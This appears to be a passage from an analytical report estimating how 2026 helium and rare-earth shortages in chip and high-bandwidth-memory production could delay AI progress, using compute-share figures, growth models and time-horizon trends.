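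Meanwhile, accelerator output kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter. Those shipments equaled an eighth of all the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Profit alone does not explain the allocation, though. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If it sold for five times as much per gigabyte before the shortage, a wafer of HBM earned about 1.7 times as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. If HBM prices were then fixed by contract, ordinary memory would earn more per wafer once its price rose by more than two-thirds, and its price rose much more than that. A maker that cared only about this quarter's profit might have moved wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory.

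Long contracts and the fear of losing Nvidia as a customer discourage such a switch. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory, so a maker that switches can still sell to AI companies. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in shipments unless the figure refers only to the memory left for buyers without contracts.

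TSMC fits the prediction less well. Its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose by about 45% between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while its smartphone revenue rose by about 5%. Phone companies got little of the growth but kept the business they already had with TSMC. Apple and Nvidia still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September. Apple can afford to pay more for iPhone processors because the phones are expensive, and TSMC says it does not "play favorites" when capacity is tight.

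### When AI chips would run short first

A fab that is cut off from an input can protect its most valuable product only if it also makes other products that it can cut back. TSMC can move some work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and it is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm. But memory fabs in South Korea and processor fabs in Taiwan cannot replace each other's lost output.

Suppose one site makes 20% of the world's HBM and a local helium shortage stops it for a month. World HBM output falls by 20% that month. AI companies already take almost all HBM, so accelerator output could fall by nearly as much about eight weeks later, when the missing stacks would have left the packaging plant inside finished chips. The shutdown would affect phones only through the price of memory. If the site still had some helium and also made ordinary memory, the owner could reduce the HBM loss by using the remaining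 gas for HBM first.

The same loss at a plant that makes only older power chips would hardly affect AI, so the total number of wafers lost worldwide is a poor guide to how many AI accelerators are lost.

### How much room do the leading AI companies have?

A fall in accelerator output would not necessarily leave the leading AI developers with fewer chips, because other companies use most of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

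| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Share of operating AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Not estimated separately |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Not estimated separately |
| These three together | Probably under 4 million | 20–30% |
| AI labs within Google and Meta | Perhaps half of what their parent companies own | About 15% |

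Together that makes 35% to 45%. Cloud companies such as Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including this could add another 5%, raising the top of the range to 50%.

The estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on a memo by OpenAI, a competitor. For Google and Meta, outsiders can only guess how much compute goes to frontier models rather than to advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. The world total of 16 million H100-equivalents is also uncertain, because it assumes that chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the leading developers' share was higher.

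The room is shrinking because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI illustrates this with a combined share of 20% that grows fourfold a year while the world's compute triples. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

One developer's share of the world's compute doubles to 40% after about two and a half years and reaches 80% after just under five, around the end of 2030. If all five developers together started at 45% and all grew at the same pace, they would need all of the world's compute by late 2028.

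A chip shortage would leave the two companies less time before they run out of room to increase their share of world compute. Suppose world compute grows only 2.5-fold in the first year instead of tripling, while the two companies still quadruple theirs. Their share rises to 32% that year instead of 27%. If normal growth then resumes, they reach 80% about eight months earlier than without the shortage.

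Taking a larger share of chips is also expensive for leading developers. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for compute, including all of the Colossus 1 data centre. That deal did not increase leading developers' combined share, because it moved compute from one of them to another. To increase their share, they have to win chips from companies that use them for other work, and Meta is unlikely to give up the accelerators it uses to choose advertisements at any ordinary price. Once only users who will not sell are left, each missing accelerator directly reduces a leading developer's compute.

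## How long would a loss of chip production delay AI?

A temporary loss of AI chips would probably delay AI by days or weeks. To delay it by many months, a shortage would have to slow the growth of chip production for years or push all later production back.

### Losing a fifth of half a year's chips

AI companies use all the chips they have installed, so the delay would depend on the total stock as well as the latest year's production. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled that year.

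Suppose the 20 million triples again in the following year, to 60 million. At a steady growth rate, the stock reaches 34.6 million after six months, so chipmakers add 14.6 million in the first half-year. Suppose a shortage removes 20% of those additions, or 2.9 million, and production then returns to its old path without making up the missing chips.

| Time since the shortage began | Stock without the shortage (millions) | Stock with it (millions) | Days behind |
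|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 34.6 | 31.7 | 29 |
| 1 year | 60 | 57.1 | 17 |
| 2 years | 180 | 177.1 | 5 |
| 3 years | 540 | 537.1 | 2 |

"Days behind" means how much earlier the stock would have reached the same size without the shortage:

days behind = 365 × ln(stock without ÷ stock with) ÷ ln 3

The delay shrinks because 2.9 million chips are a smaller and smaller share of the stock. It would shrink more slowly if compute grew more slowly. If the stock only doubled each year, the same 20% loss would leave it 22 days behind after one year and 11 days behind after two.

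### When later production slips too

A complete six-month halt in chip production could cause a delay that shrinks over time or a permanent one, depending on whether companies keep building and equipping fabs. If they do, production can restart at the level planned for that date. If they stop, production restarts where it left off, and everything after that comes six months late.

| After the halt | 1 year after it began | 2 years | 3 years |
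|---|---|---|---|
| Production returns to its old path | 93 days behind | 28 days | 9 days |
| All later production slips by six months | 6 months behind | 6 months | 6 months |

A helium shortage is more likely to cause a delay that fades, while a magnet shortage is more likely to cause a permanent one because it holds up new machines. But a long helium shortage could also postpone expansion if chipmakers lost so much revenue that they cancelled equipment orders.

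The delay gets longer each year that the growth rate stays lower. If the stock doubles every year instead of tripling, it is 4.4 months behind after one year and 8.9 months behind after two.

### From compute to time horizons

The November 2025 model of Whitfill and colleagues starts from two equations:

1. Y = F(A × C)
2. dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. F can be any smooth function.

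The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each 1% improvement takes more experiments than the last.

The result follows in three steps:

- From the first equation, the growth rate of Y is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
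- Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Algorithms therefore settle at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E.
- If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g, the growth rate of Y is γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

In the final formula, the two growth rates are proportional only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates.

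If growth is counted in doublings, compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, and halving its growth rate leaves one doubling a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, each doubling of compute brings about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured.

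The same equations apply to a temporary loss. In the earlier example, the stock of chips was 17 days behind after one year and 5 days behind after two. With an assumed λ of 1, the time horizon is about 15 days behind after one year and 8 days behind after two. It recovers more slowly than the stock because the experiments researchers missed leave the algorithms slightly worse for a while.

### The Llama and Qwen test

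If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, all trained in much the same way.

They estimated most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted lines to all 30 data points, with one shared slope but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit).

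The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same amount of text, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, but it provides little evidence about the second because the test holds algorithms fixed. It cannot show whether they improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two model families.

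The remaining flattening also matters. Allowing γ to fall as compute rises improved the fit again, to 0.972, and made the forecast delays much longer. The same slowdown in compute then delayed a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

### Why a month-long task moved from 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute. Based on those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, this slowdown delays an AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an AI that can complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

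Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. In this example, growth slows because of how much OpenAI plans to spend, not because of materials. The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative.

The dates already look too late. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. A one-month horizon, or about 167 working hours, is about 2.6 doublings away. At that pace, AI would reach it in about nine and a half months, in the autumn of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts.

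### If compute growth falls from threefold to twofold

A slowdown from threefold to twofold growth a year is a drop from 1.58 doublings a year to one. If the growth of time horizons slows in proportion, their doubling time rises from 3.6 months to about 5.7 months (3.6 × 1.58). The one-month horizon would then take 15 months to arrive instead of nine and a half, a delay of about five and a half months.

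That estimate is probably too high for a slowdown that has just begun. The proportional rule holds only once algorithmic progress has settled at its new rate, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months. Companies also need time to turn new chips into trained models, so at first they would release models trained before the slowdown.

### Does the model fit the faster trend?

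The model's figures can't explain a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months. At 0.89 horizon doublings for each compute doubling, compute would have to grow nearly 14-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Either something other than total compute has sped up progress, or the measurements overstate the change.

Time horizons were already growing faster before Qatar's helium plants stopped. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these doubling times for a larger set of tasks:

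| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so some of the acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses. Only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between the original GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. This could have inflated the growth rate in 2024, but it cannot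 explain the rise from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling roughly every four months.

Errors in the human times also seem to have little effect on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats those times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. They could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times contain a systematic error, which would move the date of any milestone by more than four months at the current pace. Many of the shortages considered here would cause a shorter delay than that.

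Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If Naam is right, milestones in real research are further away, and a lasting slowdown in compute growth would delay them by more months. For example, if the true doubling time were still seven months, the fall from threefold to twofold growth would lengthen it to 11 months.

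### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on compute, not on how much work researchers can do. Events in 2026 have made that assumption harder to defend.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence. Lifland and colleagues summarise it as finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI labour from that of additional chips.

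In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which algorithms depend equally on labour and experimental compute, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. Better algorithms are only one source of overall progress, and they get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12.

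In such a model, labour can partly replace missing chips. If a company lost 20% of its experimental compute, 25% more labour would keep its algorithms improving at the same pace, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The company would still have less compute for training.

Whitfill and colleagues check their main result with a version of their model that includes labour. This version gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experiments one-third. The table applies it to a fall in compute growth from threefold to twofold. The last row uses a simpler calculation, which assumes that compute drives only the old seven-month trend and something else provides the rest of today's growth.

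| Assumption | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Compute drives all progress | 5.7 months |
| Human staff also matter and grow 1.6-fold a year | 5.2 months |
| AI also multiplies research labour by ten during the year | 4.3 months |
| Compute drives only the old seven-month trend | 4.4 months |

So AI labour could remove much of the delay, though the last two rows are probably too optimistic because AI labour also runs on accelerators, and a chip shortage would reduce how much is available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR was studying a company whose compute was growing quickly, so its finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

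### Would a fixed number of chips be enough?

Two economic papers on slowing AI development for safety use a rival model. In both *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the speed of progress is

φ(F) × √(research compute)

F is the current level of ability, and φ rises with F because more capable AI is better at research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast by the time AI can outperform top human experts as it did when AI could first automate coding. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research.

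The two approaches give very different estimates of the delay from a lasting slowdown. Suppose a milestone is 12 months away if compute keeps growing fourfold a year, but growth then falls to twofold.

- By the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the milestone takes 24 months.
- By the square-root formula, it takes 14 months.

In the square-root model, progress continues even if compute stops growing, because researchers keep making discoveries with the chips they have. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires compute to keep growing.

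Both papers assume the square root without deriving it from data on chip shortages. Still, their model is probably the better guide to the first few months of a slowdown, when researchers can keep using existing chips and ideas. Over several years, diminishing returns should matter more, and the longer delays become more plausible. Epoch AI's view is between the two. Epoch describes compute growth as the key physical trend behind frontier progress but doesn't expect progress to stop if that growth slows, since companies could still train new models and their chips would still improve.

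The choice of model matters much less for a temporary loss. When production falls by 20% for six months, as in the first example, the square-root formula gives a delay of eight or nine days for a milestone one or two years away. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues gave 15 and 8 days.

### What forecasters did during the shortage

AI forecasters moved their dates earlier while Qatar's helium was cut off. In April 2026, a month after the plants stopped, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

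The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most.

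None of the forecasting methods in the November summary includes helium, rare earths or chip production as a separate input. They extrapolate measures such as researchers' productivity, the share of tasks that AI has automated, and AI's research judgement. A material shortage could still affect the group's forecasts through their assumptions about compute. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) expected growth in training compute to slow, and AI progress to slow with it, leaving aside the effects of AI automation. The AI Futures Project also noted that the August forecasts were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

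The earlier dates do not rule out an effect from the shortage. A forecast combines all the news since the last one, so a two-week delay would not be visible in a revision of more than a year. The methods in the November update gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a range far too wide to detect a small delay. Forecasters may also have been correcting for having expected progress to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted too little.

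It was also too early to see much of an effect. If a fab stops, AI compute starts to fall behind only about five months later, because packaging takes about two months and installation about three. Helium lost in March could hardly have affected working compute before August, and helium stocks would have delayed the effect further. The earlier estimate of those stocks suggests that, without new suppliers, large chipmakers might have run out between October 2026 and January 2027. AI compute would then have started to fall behind between about March and June 2027. The evidence that fabs kept running in 2026 is therefore much more useful than the forecasts for judging whether the shortage slowed AI.

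### Mild, severe and extreme shortages

The scenarios below assume that AI compute would otherwise triple each year and that leading developers lose the same share of chips as everyone else. If leading developers outbid other users, the delay to frontier AI would be shorter.

For helium, the calculation is the same as in the first example, and production returns to its old path after the shortage. For rare earths, the scenarios assume that new machines provide a third of the growth in AI chip production. Better chip designs and the conversion of existing fabs to AI chips provide the rest. The compute delay is then:

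one-third × share of new machines missing × length of the shortage

| Shortage | Assumptions | Delay to compute | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild helium | AI chip output falls 2% for three months | Under a day after one year | Under a day |
| Severe helium | AI chip output falls 20% for six months | 17 days after one year, 5 after two | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Extreme helium | AI chip output halves for six months | 43 days after one year, 14 after two | 3 to 6 weeks |
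| Mild rare-earth | A fifth of new machines are missing for six months but arrive later | Up to 12 days, then fading | Up to 12 days |
| Severe rare-earth | No new machines for six months, and makers never catch up | 2 months, lasting | 1 to 2 months |
| Extreme rare-earth | No new machines for two years | 8 months, lasting | 4 to 8 months |

In the last column, the shorter delays mostly come from the square-root formula and the longer ones from the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The one-third share of growth from new machines is a guess. If the share were two-thirds, the compute delays for rare earths would double.

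The mild helium case resembles 2026, except that no AI chipmaker is known to have lost even 2% of its output. The severe case could happen if memory fabs in South Korea ran out of helium before new deliveries arrived, since fabs elsewhere could not quickly make up for the lost high-bandwidth memory.

The extreme helium case would take more than one disaster. If Qatar and Wyoming both stopped producing, the world would still have about 47% of its usual helium supply. By the highest estimates, chipmakers and health care together use about 55% of the usual supply, so they could get about 85% of what they need if suppliers cut off everyone else. For AI chip output to halve, stocks would also have to be empty and the remaining helium would have to be stuck where chipmakers couldn't get it.

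The extreme rare-earth case is also unlikely, because makers of chipmaking machines need few magnets and can outbid carmakers for them. A shortage of yttrium coatings is easier to imagine. If it forced fabs to stop some of their etching machines, it would reduce current output, as a helium shortage would. A 20% fall in AI chip output for six months would again delay AI by one to two weeks, in addition to any delay from missing machines.

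A new shortage would probably come too late to affect a forecast for mid-2027. If fabs ran out of helium in January 2027, AI compute would start to fall behind around June. A shortage that stopped a manufacturer from finishing a chipmaking machine that January would take longer to affect AI compute, because the machine would not have started work until about July and its first chips would not have entered service until early 2028.
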